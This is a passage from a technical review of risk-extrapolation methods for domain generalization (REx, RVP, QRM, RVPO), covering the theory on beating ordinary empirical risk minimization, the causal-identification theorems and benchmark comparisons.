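| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | −1, −1, 3 | 1.0 |
| Ball that reaches the MM-REx corner (c ≈ 5.66) | −1.68, −0.17, 2.85 | 1.039 |

The larger ball gives a slightly higher value than MM-REx because it contains weights that MM-REx excludes. The two objectives would be equal for this model if $c$ were about 5.35.

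### Is RVP equivalent to MM-REx?

With two environments, it is. The higher risk is then always exactly one standard deviation above the average, so

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}} = \bar R + (1-2\lambda_{\min})\,\mathrm{SD}(R).$$

The value $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, which reaches the Colored MNIST test environment, corresponds to a penalty of 15 standard deviations.

Xie and colleagues claim the equivalence holds more generally. They prove that for any given model and dataset, some value of $c$ makes RVP equal to MM-REx. But training compares many models under a single $c$, and the matching value differs between models because it depends on how many standard deviations the highest risk is above the average. That number ranges from $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, when one environment is easier than the rest, to $\sqrt{m-1}$, when one is harder. With three environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the matching $c$ can range from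 2.83 to 5.66.

The two objectives can even rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A has risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and model B has risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Their standard deviations are the same (0.141) and A has the lower average, so RVP ranks A above B for every $c$, as does V-REx for every $\beta$. MM-REx ranks B above A for every negative $\lambda_{\min}$. At $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, for instance, the objective is 1.1 for A and 0.8 for B. B is worse than A in the second environment and equal in the other two, but its higher average shrinks the gap between its average and largest risks, which MM-REx penalizes.

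Xie and colleagues also prove results that hold with high probability for many models at once. These results concern a ball small enough to fit within the limit on the weights, like the first ball in the table, so they give a lower bound on MM-REx rather than an equivalence. The objectives do agree as the penalty goes to infinity.

### When the risks are nearly equal

RVP and V-REx weight the environments very differently once training has brought their risks close together. In RVP, each environment's weight in the next gradient step is the $\lambda_e$ in the formula above, which depends on the pattern of the risks but not on the size of the gaps between them. In V-REx, the weights approach equality as the gaps shrink.

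| Risks | V-REx weights, β = 20 | RVP weights, c = 3.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.26, 0.19, 1.07 | −1, 0, 2 |
| 0.332, 0.333, 0.335 | 0.327, 0.332, 0.341 | −1, 0, 2 |

(Both sets of weights add up to 1 here, which means dividing the usual V-REx weights by 3.)

The V-REx penalty is $\frac{\beta}{m}\mathrm{SD}(R)$ times $\mathrm{SD}(R)$, so with a fixed $\beta$ it acts as an RVP penalty whose coefficient shrinks, making it less conservative, as the risks converge. RVP, like MM-REx, can instead hold the risks exactly equal with a finite coefficient. But RVP responds as strongly to a gap of 0.001, which may be sampling error, as to a gap of 0.1. With two environments, its weights on the risks also jump when the risks change order, as they do in MM-REx.

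### Setting the penalty from a confidence level

Xie and colleagues use the population view to choose $c$. For a fixed model and a large number $m$ of environments, the average training risk is approximately normally distributed around the population average, by the central limit theorem. The probability that the population average is below $\bar R + c\,\mathrm{SD}(R)$ then approaches $\Phi(c\sqrt m)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting this probability to 97.5% gives $c = 1.96/\sqrt m$, or 1.13 for three environments.

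This guarantee applies to the average risk over all environments, not to the risk in any one new environment. As the number of training environments grows, $c$ falls to zero and RVP turns into ERM. That makes sense for estimating an average, but it provides no protection against an unusually bad environment.

The rule also leads to weak penalties. On risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a $c$ of 1.13 gives weights of −0.07, 0.23 and 0.84, barely outside the ordinary mixtures that group DRO covers. For the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the rule gives a $c$ of 1.39. With error rates as the risks, classifying by colour then scores 0.219 and classifying by shape scores 0.25, so RVP would choose colour. RVP would choose shape only if $c$ were above 2.

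Three environments are also far too few for the central limit theorem to apply. Even if risks in the population are normally distributed, the nominal 97.5% bound holds only about 87% of the time, because the standard deviation is only a rough estimate. The bound probably holds even less often for a trained model, because training selects for a low value of the bound.

Xie and colleagues tested the rule on VLCS and on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three sources at a time and recorded the accuracy on the worst of all four. On PACS, this worst-case accuracy averaged 87.0% for RVP, 86.7% for group DRO and 86.2% for ERM over the four choices of held-out source. On VLCS, the averages were 73.1% for RVP, 72.6% for group DRO and 72.9% for ERM. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. They also reported the best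 accuracy reached at any point in training, which requires access to the test data. On PACS, RVP and V-REx did about as well with a coefficient of 10 as with 1, and both lost accuracy at 100.

On Colored MNIST, they found that RVP, V-REx and IRM learned to use the digits, while ERM and group DRO did not. They also trained networks only to have equal risks, not low ones, at a level that rose during training. These networks did not use the digits, so equal risk was not enough to make them use shape. After 100 epochs, one network's predictions followed the colour, and after 200 epochs it predicted the opposite of the colour.

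### Quantile Risk Minimization

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set a goal that concerns a single new environment. They argue that good average performance can hide serious failures, while preparing for the worst possible case makes a model too cautious. Their method, Quantile Risk Minimization (QRM), looks for the model with the lowest risk level $t$ that holds in a chosen share $\alpha$ of environments:

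$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim \mathcal Q}\bigl(R_e(\theta)\le t\bigr)\ge\alpha,$$

where $\mathcal Q$ is the population of environments. At $\alpha=0.5$ this minimizes the median risk, and at $\alpha=1$ it minimizes the worst case. An $\alpha$ of 0.9 means that the model should do at least as well as $t$ in nine new environments out of ten.

The practical algorithm, EQRM, repeats four steps:

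1. Compute the model's average loss in each training environment.
2. Fit a probability distribution to these few numbers.
3. Find the $\alpha$-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Change the model's parameters to lower that quantile.

If the fitted distribution is normal, the quantile is $\bar R + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation computed by dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$. This is RVP, except that the coefficient does not shrink as the number of environments grows. By default, EQRM instead uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each observed risk and averages the curves. Their tails extend beyond the highest training risk, so this version also extrapolates.

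The choice of distribution matters when there are few environments. For risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the 90% quantile is 0.53 with a normal distribution and about 0.575 with the default kernel estimate. The 99% quantiles are 0.69 and about 0.745.

### What the theory guarantees

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$F_\theta^{-1}(\alpha-\epsilon_2)\ \le\ \hat F_\theta^{-1}(\alpha) + \epsilon_1$$

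for every model in the class at once. Here $\hat F_\theta^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the quantile estimated in training and $F_\theta^{-1}$ gives the true quantiles. The error $\epsilon_1$ vanishes as the number of examples per environment grows, and $\epsilon_2$ vanishes as the number of environments grows. The theorem makes no assumption about the type of shift, but it does require the environments to be independent draws from one population.

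In the full version in Eastwood and colleagues' appendix, the probability that the bound fails includes the term $8N\exp(-m\epsilon^2/64)$, where $m$ is the number of environments and $N$ measures the variety of risk distributions that the models can produce. Even with $N=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this term falls below 5% only with more than 32,000 environments. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, but with six environments the term is above 1 for any $\epsilon$, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

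As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight on the standard deviation grows without limit and EQRM converges to the lowest-risk model among those with equal risks across environments. The kernel version converges to this model only if the width of the bell curves shrinks to zero solely when the risks become equal. Only one of the three rules tried for setting the width has this property.

They then give conditions under which the equal-risk model is the causal predictor. The label must be a linear function of observed variables plus noise, the models must be linear, the loss must be squared error, and the causal predictor must have the same risk everywhere. The environments must also differ enough that no other linear rule has equal risks as low as the causal predictor's. This last condition is weaker than the one in Krueger and colleagues' theorem. For example, setting each effect of the label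 to a new value in one environment is enough, provided the remaining variables vary enough to separate their influences.

The chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ shows why the last condition matters. Suppose that only the variance of $X_1$ differs between environments, while the noise in $Y$ has variance 2 and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1. The rule $\hat Y = \frac13X_1+\frac23X_2$ has a risk of 0.67 in every environment, while the causal rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has a risk of 2. Equalizing risks therefore leads to a rule that relies mostly on an effect of the label. (The appendix says that the solution here uses only $X_1$ or only $X_2$ whenever the two noise variances differ, but the minimum lies between these extremes.)

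### Comparison with V-REx

On Colored MNIST, EQRM and V-REx did equally well. Eastwood and colleagues also ran EQRM on five image collections from DomainBed, a standard set of benchmarks, and took the V-REx and ERM results from DomainBed's published tables.

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | V-REx | EQRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, random starting weights | 27.9 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 53.4 ± 1.7 |
| Colored MNIST, after a phase of ERM | 27.9 | 71.6 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 0.4 |
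| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.4 | 67.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 41.0 |
| Average of the five collections | 63.3 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

EQRM's lead of 2.2 points over V-REx on the five collections comes mostly from DomainNet. Without it, the averages are 69.9% for EQRM, 69.0% for V-REx and 68.9% for ERM. The training procedures also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the quantile objective. EQRM began with a phase of ERM and then continued at a much lower learning rate, which the authors say seems to stabilize methods of this kind. With settings chosen using validation data from the test environment, the averages were 65.1% for EQRM, 65.0% for ERM and 62.5% for V-REx.

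QRM is better suited to data with many environments, such as iWildCam, which consists of wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, with 182 species to identify. EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$ had a 90% quantile risk of 1.81 over the test cameras, compared with 2.73 for ERM. With $\alpha=0.99$, its highest risk at any test camera was 3.55, compared with 5.25 for ERM. This version also had a lower mean risk (0.99 against 1.31), but its mean accuracy was 71.3% and ERM's was 71.5%. It seems to have made about as many mistakes as ERM, but with less confidence. The test did not include V-REx.

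On OGB-MolPCBA, a chemistry dataset with 44,930 training environments, EQRM with $\alpha = 0.99$ reduced the worst test risk from ERM's 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053. Each environment has only 3.6 molecules on average, so much of the variation in risk may be chance. The paper's quantiles for IRM and group DRO are copies of the iWildCam figures, so only the comparison with ERM is usable.

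### How much a few environments can show

Most of the benchmarks used to test REx have between two and five training environments. If the risks of a fixed model in three training environments and one new environment are all drawn from the same population, the new risk is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, so it has a one in four chance of being the highest. With six training environments, the chance is one in seven. The highest of three observed risks can therefore serve as a 75% bound without further assumptions, but any higher bound from three environments depends on the assumed shape of the tail. A 99% bound without that assumption requires 99 training environments.

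Even if the risks are normally distributed, a fitted 99% quantile is at or above a new environment's risk about 91% of the time with three training environments and 96% with six. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) also questions using a model's training risks as a substitute for its risks elsewhere, because training has adapted the model to those environments. The bound by Eastwood and colleagues accounts for this in principle, since it holds for every model at once, but it requires a very large number of environments. They acknowledge that $\alpha$ has "a less precise interpretation" when there are few environments, but say it still controls how cautious the model is.

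The probabilities are hard to take literally in their Colored MNIST experiments. They tried values of $\alpha$ from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$, which amount to penalties of about 14 to 45 standard deviations. They needed an approximation to $\Phi^{-1}$ because a computer would round such values to 1. The test environment is also far outside the population that the training environments suggest. The colour rule's training error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.15 and a sample standard deviation of 0.07, so its test error rate of 0.9 is 10.6 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value that high is about one in $10^{26}$. Colored MNIST calls for extrapolation along a known direction of change, and random sampling does little to explain why the penalty works there.

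The statistical argument is much stronger when someone has actually sampled the environments. Eastwood and colleagues suggest picking 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the model in all US hospitals. They acknowledge that real environments are rarely independent, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals could invalidate the guarantee.

### Variance across rewards

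Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply a similar penalty to the training of language models by reinforcement learning. A grader scores each response on several objectives, such as accuracy and completeness, and the usual method averages the scores. A response can then make up for a failure on one objective by doing very well on another. RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) first standardizes the scores on each objective across a group of responses to the same prompt. It then combines a response's standardized scores $Z_1,\ldots,Z_M$ with a soft minimum:

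$$A = -\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M e^{-kZ_j}\right)\ \approx\ \bar Z - \frac k2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_1,\ldots,Z_M).$$

The approximation holds when $k$ times the differences between scores is small. The formula approaches the plain average as $k$ goes to zero and the lowest score as $k$ grows.

V-REx compares the same loss across environments, whereas RVPO compares different objectives on the same response. RVPO's objectives are all known in advance, so there is no population of objectives to generalize to. We can therefore infer little about whether V-REx generalizes to new environments from evidence that RVPO works.

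The soft minimum also gives every objective a positive weight, so raising any score raises the total, as in group DRO but not always in REx. An explicit variance penalty, $\bar Z - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, can give some objectives negative weights, as V-REx can. With $\beta=1$, raising a score that is already more than 0.5 above the response's average lowers the total.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, which grades answers to 5,000 health questions. Each entry below gives the score at the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) and then at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

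| Way of combining rewards | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardized scores (GDPO) | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| One overall score from the grader | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| Lowest score only | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Explicit variance penalty, β = 1 | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
| RVPO, k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

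RVPO's clearest advantage over averaging is that its scores fall less in the later part of training. But at the best checkpoint of the largest model, its lead over using only the lowest score is about 0.01, within the variation between runs. The methods were about equally accurate on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In tests of calling software tools, RVPO learned the required format sooner but ended with similar accuracy.

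The results depend heavily on the coefficient. In single runs of the 7B model, constant values of $k$ from 0.25 to 10 gave final scores between 0.010 and 0.129, with no steady trend. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training gave 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. The first schedule, chosen from this search, averaged 0.152 over five runs. The explicit penalty was also unreliable across model sizes. The $\beta$ chosen for the 7B model beat averaging by a wide margin at 7B, but its final score was far below averaging's at 3B.

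RVPO also shares REx's difficulty in telling a neglected objective from a noisy one. In a test on the 3B model, the grader's verdict on the weakest objective was flipped half of the time. RVPO gave that objective 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, while the method that uses only the lowest score gave it 2.10 times. The noise had no detectable effect on the HealthBench scores, but the test covered only random errors, not errors that a model could learn to exploit.

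## The sceptical case: ordinary training is hard to beat without further assumptions

One defence of REx assumes that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but by more, and the other assumes that they will be random draws from the same population. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, ask what a learner can achieve knowing only that future risks will be weighted sums of the training risks. They conclude that no method learns from new environments faster than ERM, or ERM with some added noise.

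### One round, and a finite list of corners

Robust training can be described as a one-round game in which the learner picks a model and an adversary then picks the test environment from an allowed set. The adversary's best choice is always a single training environment under group DRO and one of the $m$ extrapolated corners under MM-REx, even though the MM-REx set contains infinitely many affine combinations. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that this formal notion of extrapolation doesn't capture the intuition that extrapolating should be fundamentally harder than interpolating. They also think preparing for the worst case is often too cautious, since nobody normally chooses test environments to hurt the model.

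The algebra is right, but a corner can still lie far outside the training data, as the Colored MNIST test environment does. The argument does show that MM-REx helps only if the real test environment resembles one of the corners or lies between them.

### The repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a game with many rounds instead. Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. The player chooses a model $\theta_t$.
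2. The adversary sees the model and chooses weights $\lambda_{t,e}$ on the training environments.
3. The player suffers the weighted risk $f_t(\theta_t)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}R_e(\theta_t)$ and can use $f_t$ in later rounds.

The player's score after $T$ rounds is the *regret*, the total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta).$$

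If regret grows more slowly than $T$ (*sublinear* regret), the player's average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model. A natural version of ERM in this game refits the model to all the environments seen so far.

Colored MNIST shows how much the change of game matters. Suppose an ideal ERM learner has seen the two training environments and then faces the reversed environment in every round. In the first reversed round, the model predicts from colour and gets 90% of the labels wrong. Colour then agrees with the label in only 60% of the pooled data, so the refitted model predicts from shape and its error rate falls to 25%. After nine reversed rounds, colour agrees with the label in less than a quarter of the pooled data, so ERM predicts the opposite of the colour, with an error rate of 10%. A model that always predicts from shape makes far fewer errors in the first reversed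 round, but from the fourteenth round on it has made more errors in total than ERM.

Standard domain generalization ends after the first reversed round, because the learner never gets labels from the test environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues say they intend their game to supplement the one-round setting, not replace it.

### Logarithmic regret for mixtures

The theorems assume that the loss is *strongly convex* in the model's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. If the adversary can only play mixtures, earlier work on online learning implies that ERM's regret grows no faster than $\log T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate, even if it knows every training risk in advance. Under optimal play, the regret is more than

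$$\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\log T,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of the risks, and $g$ is the steepest slope that the adversary can force whatever the player does.

In a model with one parameter and two environments with risks $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$, both curvatures are 2. The player's safest point is $\theta=0$, where each risk has a slope of magnitude 2, so $g=2$ and the lower bound is $0.125\log T$. After 100 rounds that is about 0.6, while the guarantee for ERM, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, is about 21. ERM therefore has the optimal growth rate, but another algorithm could still beat it by a large constant factor. The lower bound is also zero when a single model is best in every environment, because $g$ is then zero.

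### How negative weights destroy convexity

The results change once the adversary can use negative weights. The proof uses two convex risks, which for $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ are

$$R_1=\theta^2,\qquad R_2=\theta^4+\tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Weights of 2 and −1 give $2R_1-R_2=\frac32\theta^2-\theta^4$, which curves downwards once $\theta$ is above 0.5 and has no minimum.

| θ | R₁ | R₂ | 2R₁ − R₂ | MM-REx, λ_min = −1 |
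|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | −10 | 32 |
| 3 | 9 | 85.5 | −67.5 | 162 |

The adversary plays $2R_1-R_2$ whenever the player's $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, and $R_1$ otherwise. The player's loss is then never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the adversary plays $R_1$. If that happens in at least half of the rounds, the player would have done better with $\theta=0$, which has zero loss. If it happens less often, $\theta=2$ would have had a loss of −10 in most rounds. Either way the regret grows in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

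Plain ERM cycles between $\theta=0$ and $\theta=2$ here if $\theta$ must stay between −2 and 2. It starts at 0, encounters $2R_1-R_2$, and moves to 2, where that risk is lower. It then encounters $R_1$ and incurs a loss of 4 per round until the pooled loss is lowest at 0 again. In every seven rounds, it uses $\theta=2$ five times and $\theta=0$ twice, for a total loss of 20. The best fixed model, $\theta=0$, has a total loss of zero.

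This adversary is very strong because it sees the current model, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider one that fixes its whole sequence in advance. They use a problem about networks to show that sublinear regret is still NP-hard to achieve. A *stable set* is a group of points with no links between them, and finding the size of the largest one is NP-hard, even approximately. This size is related to a sum computed by spreading a total weight of 1 over the points, then adding the squared weights and twice the product of the weights at the ends of each link. The smallest possible sum is 1 divided by the size of the largest stable set. In a chain of three points, for example, the largest stable set has two points, and putting half of the weight on each end gives the smallest sum, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

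This total is an affine combination of two strongly convex functions, so the adversary can play it in every round. A fast algorithm with sublinear regret could be used to estimate the size of the largest stable set to within a factor of two. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the resulting gap between interpolation and extrapolation exponential, but NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P ≠ NP.

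### The square-root bound and noisy ERM

Even with unlimited computing power, regret against the adversary that commits in advance must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. The proof adapts a standard result about following expert advice. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain, another never does, and a fair coin flip decides the weather each day. Over 100 days, any player will be right on 50 on average, while the luckier forecaster will be right on about 54. Over 10,000 days, the expected gap grows to about 40. The published proof changes the two underlying risks from round to round, although they are fixed in the game. This is easy to repair, because three fixed environments are enough to reproduce the example with two forecasters.

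Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, had already shown how to achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate. Their player uses follow-the-perturbed-leader, a noisy form of ERM that minimizes the past losses plus a random linear function of the parameters. Their guarantee requires bounded parameters, losses with bounded slopes, and an *optimization oracle*, a procedure that nearly minimizes any non-convex function it is given. They consider the oracle reasonable because gradient descent seems to find nearly optimal solutions for deep networks. The guarantee also holds if the adversary reacts to past moves, as long as it can't see the current one.

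The noise is essential because an adversary can compute every move of a deterministic player in advance, including all the moves in the loop above. Plain ERM can therefore have linear regret even against a fixed sequence. The $\sqrt T$ regret bound also grows in proportion to $d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, a model with a million parameters would need about $10^{18}$ rounds before the bound on its average regret fell below 1.

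### What follows for REx

Regret, the measure used in the theorems, can rank methods in the opposite order from risk. In the counterexample, MM-REx chooses $\theta=0$ and has zero loss in every round, but its regret is 10 per round because $\theta=2$ would have had a loss of −10 each time. ERM's loss and regret are both about 2.9 per round. MM-REx is therefore better for anyone who cares about the size of the errors, even though ERM has lower regret.

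MM-REx also does not minimize the combination that is unbounded below. When $\lambda_{\min}$ is negative, its objective is always at least the highest training risk. At $\theta=2$, the objective is 32, not −10.

Losing convexity can still make training stop at a poor solution. The two risks in the example are equal at $\theta=0$ and at about 0.71, where both are 0.5. With $\beta=1000$, V-REx has a second local minimum near $\theta=0.69$, and gradient descent with small steps will stop there if it starts from a larger $\theta$. Both risks are then about 0.47, although a model with no errors exists.

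The NP-hardness proof concerns one fixed combination of the two risks, whereas MM-REx minimizes the largest of several combinations. The hardness still carries over if the first environment is much noisier than the second. The noise adds a large constant to the first environment's risk, which makes it the higher risk for every model, so MM-REx minimizes the hard combination plus a constant. This worst-case result doesn't show that REx is hard to optimize on ordinary data.

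A more serious limitation is that the hard cases depend on negative probabilities. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a regression problem with the two risks in the table. All its labels are zero, so $\theta=0$ predicts every one correctly. Weights of 2 and −1 on its environments give one example a probability of 2 and two others probabilities of $-\frac13$ and $-\frac23$. The model with $\theta=2$ scores well only because errors on the last two examples reduce its weighted loss.

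If an affine combination is a real distribution, its risk is an average of losses on examples. The rules of the game require the loss on each example to be strongly convex, so the average is strongly convex too and ERM keeps its logarithmic regret. The three harder results therefore all rely on combinations that are not real distributions. This weakens the claim that extrapolation is intrinsically harder. It also means that ERM keeps its logarithmic regret in real environments outside the convex hull, such as the reversed one in Colored MNIST, provided that the losses are strongly convex and the learner gets feedback.

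Deep networks don't have strongly convex losses, and the game includes no causal structure that a learner could use to decide which features to trust. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves suspect that reweighting the training distributions may be the wrong model of new environments. They also say that REx came without formal guarantees, citing the 2020 preprint. The final version by Krueger and colleagues has theorems on recovering causal mechanisms, but none that bounds regret or the risk in a new environment.

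### What it takes to improve on ERM

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, point out that the repeated game assumes unlimited data in every environment. They study finite samples from environments drawn at random from any population, and bound how far ERM's average risk in new environments can exceed the best available model's. The bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of environments. They argue that anyone proposing a rival method should either prove a faster rate or state assumptions about how the data arise that let its models extrapolate.

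But their bound is too loose to be informative about ERM on a typical benchmark. For a loss between 0 and 1, one of its terms alone is about 1.57 with three environments at 90% confidence, and bringing that term down to 0.1 takes about 740 environments. Li and colleagues also give V-REx some qualified support. In at least 90% of environments, a model's risk is at most its population average plus three population standard deviations, so a model whose risk varies little is safer. But a small variance among the training environments need not mean a small variance in the population. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that penalties such as REx's can raise the training risk so much that the model does worse everywhere. It reports that, on most problems, specialized methods had a smaller performance gap between familiar and new environments than ERM did, but performed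 worse in the new ones.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes the conditions for beating ERM more precise, measuring performance by average error over a population of environments. No predictor that uses only the input can beat the best predictor for the pooled population. A predictor that also uses information about the environment can do better if the best answer for the same input varies between environments. The gain is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest margin between the two most likely labels and $\epsilon$ is how often two randomly chosen descriptions of the environment lead to different best answers.

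Suppose that colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in half of all environments and 10% in the other half. The best predictor without information about the environment uses shape and has an error rate of 25%. A predictor that is also given the kind of environment can follow the colour or reverse it, which lowers the error rate to 12.5%. The theorem guarantees about 6.6 percentage points of this 12.5-point reduction. But if all the training data come from the first half, ERM learns the colour rule, whose average error over the population is 52.5%. REx could then beat ERM even on average by finding the shape rule. The theorem compares predictors on the pooled population, whereas REx is meant for cases where the pooled training data misrepresent that population.

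In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, adding information about the environment raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5% in predicting how individual annotators would rate the sentiment of a sentence. IRM and group DRO, which don't use such information at test time, reached 48.1% and 49.1%. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, adding environment information raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that average error can hide total failure in a quarter of environments. They seek a model whose error stays below a threshold in nearly every environment, and assume only that such a model exists and that the training environments are a random sample. Under these assumptions, minimizing the highest training error works without any negative weights if the sample is large enough. However, the sample has to include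 environments where a model could fail. If colour misleads in 5% of environments, it takes 59 random environments to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

With fewer environments, a method has to rely on structure. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that without limits on how environments differ, this kind of theory can't guarantee that performance carries over to new ones, whereas shared structure can restore the guarantee. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyse a linear model in which environments shift the inputs. With one input it is

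$$X=A+\eta,\qquad Y=bX+\xi,$$

where $A$ is the environment's shift and a hidden cause can make the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated. Let $\eta$ have a variance of 1, $\xi$ a variance of 2, and their covariance be 1. If the mean square of $A$ can be as large as $M$, the best coefficient for the worst case is $b+1/(M+1)$.

| Coefficient | Risk without shifts | Worst risk for M = 9 |
|---|---|---|
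| b + 1 (ERM on unshifted data) | 1 | 10 |
| b + 0.1 (best for M = 9) | 1.81 | 1.9 |
| b (causal) | 2 | 2 |

ERM is the best choice if nothing will shift, but it does very badly when shifts are large. Finding the other two coefficients requires separating $b$ from the effect of the correlated noise, which takes training environments that shift $X$. With many inputs, the training environments have to cover every direction in which the test environment might shift. Kostin and colleagues prove that invariance methods can exploit this structure when the training shifts are varied enough, and that existing robust methods are suboptimal when the shifts are not. On gene expression data, the robust methods fell further behind the best achievable error as more of the test data came from unseen environments. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the requirement of sufficient and diverse training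 environments impractical and the guarantees that depend on it weak.

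## Does equal risk pick out the causal predictor?

REx needs assumptions about how the data arise, and Krueger and colleagues supply some in two theorems about causes. Both give conditions under which a predictor that *satisfies REx*, meaning the lowest-risk one among those with exactly equal risks, must be the causal predictor. They share three assumptions:

1. The inputs include every direct cause of the label.
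2. The environments differ through interventions on the inputs and never on the mechanism that produces the label.
3. The data are homoskedastic, so the causal predictor has the same expected loss at every input.

### Theorem 1: three interventions on each input

Suppose that every variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. Suppose also that, for each input, the training data include three environments that each fix that input at a different value, regardless of its causes. Then any linear predictor that satisfies REx under squared error has the causal coefficients (Theorem 1). With $p$ inputs, this takes $3p$ environments.

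The proof adapts one by Peters and colleagues. Write the label's mechanism as $Y=\sum_i c_iX_i+\varepsilon$ and the predictor as $\hat Y=\sum_i b_iX_i$. With $a_i=c_i-b_i$ for the errors in the coefficients, the prediction error is

$$Y-\hat Y=\sum_i a_iX_i+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose that some of the $a_i$ are not zero. Among the inputs with a nonzero $a_i$, choose one, $X_j$, that has no effect on the others, even indirectly. Such an input always exists because causes don't run in circles. Holding $X_j$ at the value $x$ then leaves the rest of the prediction error unchanged. If $S$ stands for that rest, the risk is

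$$R(x)=\mathbb E[(a_jx+S)^2]=a_j^2x^2+2a_j\mathbb E[S]\,x+\mathbb E[S^2].$$

This is a parabola in $x$, so it takes any given value at most twice. Three different values of $x$ therefore can't all give the same risk, which contradicts the assumption of equal risks. So every $a_i$ must be zero.

Krueger and colleagues compare each intervention with an undisturbed environment. Their version of the quadratic has a sign error in its constant term, but the argument depends only on the number of roots. Comparing the three interventions with each other also works, so the theorem doesn't require an undisturbed environment.

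Two interventions on $X_j$ may not be enough to reveal an error. If $S$ averages zero, holding $X_j$ at 5 and at −5 gives the same risk whatever $a_j$ is. Adding a third value, such as 0, reveals the error.

The proof uses only the equality of the risks, so the predictor doesn't need to have the lowest risk. But matching risks requires more environments than matching whole error distributions. According to *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Peters and colleagues, who match the distributions, need only one intervention per input plus a baseline.

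Like invariant causal prediction, the theorem doesn't suit images. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the theorem would require 2,352 environments, each with one pixel held fixed.

### Theorem 2: every possible intervention

Theorem 2 drops the assumption of linearity. The predictor can be any function that maps each input to a probability distribution over labels. The loss must be a *strictly proper scoring rule*, such as log loss, which means that only the true distribution achieves the lowest expected loss. Under these conditions, a predictor that satisfies REx over every intervention on the inputs predicts the label's distribution given its direct causes.

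The proof has two steps:

1. The causal predictor has equal risk everywhere. The label's distribution given its causes never changes, and homoskedasticity keeps the expected loss the same whichever inputs are common.
2. Any other predictor differs from the causal one at some input $x$. In the environment that fixes all inputs at $x$, the label follows the causal distribution, so the other predictor has a higher risk there. If its risk is equal everywhere, it is higher everywhere.

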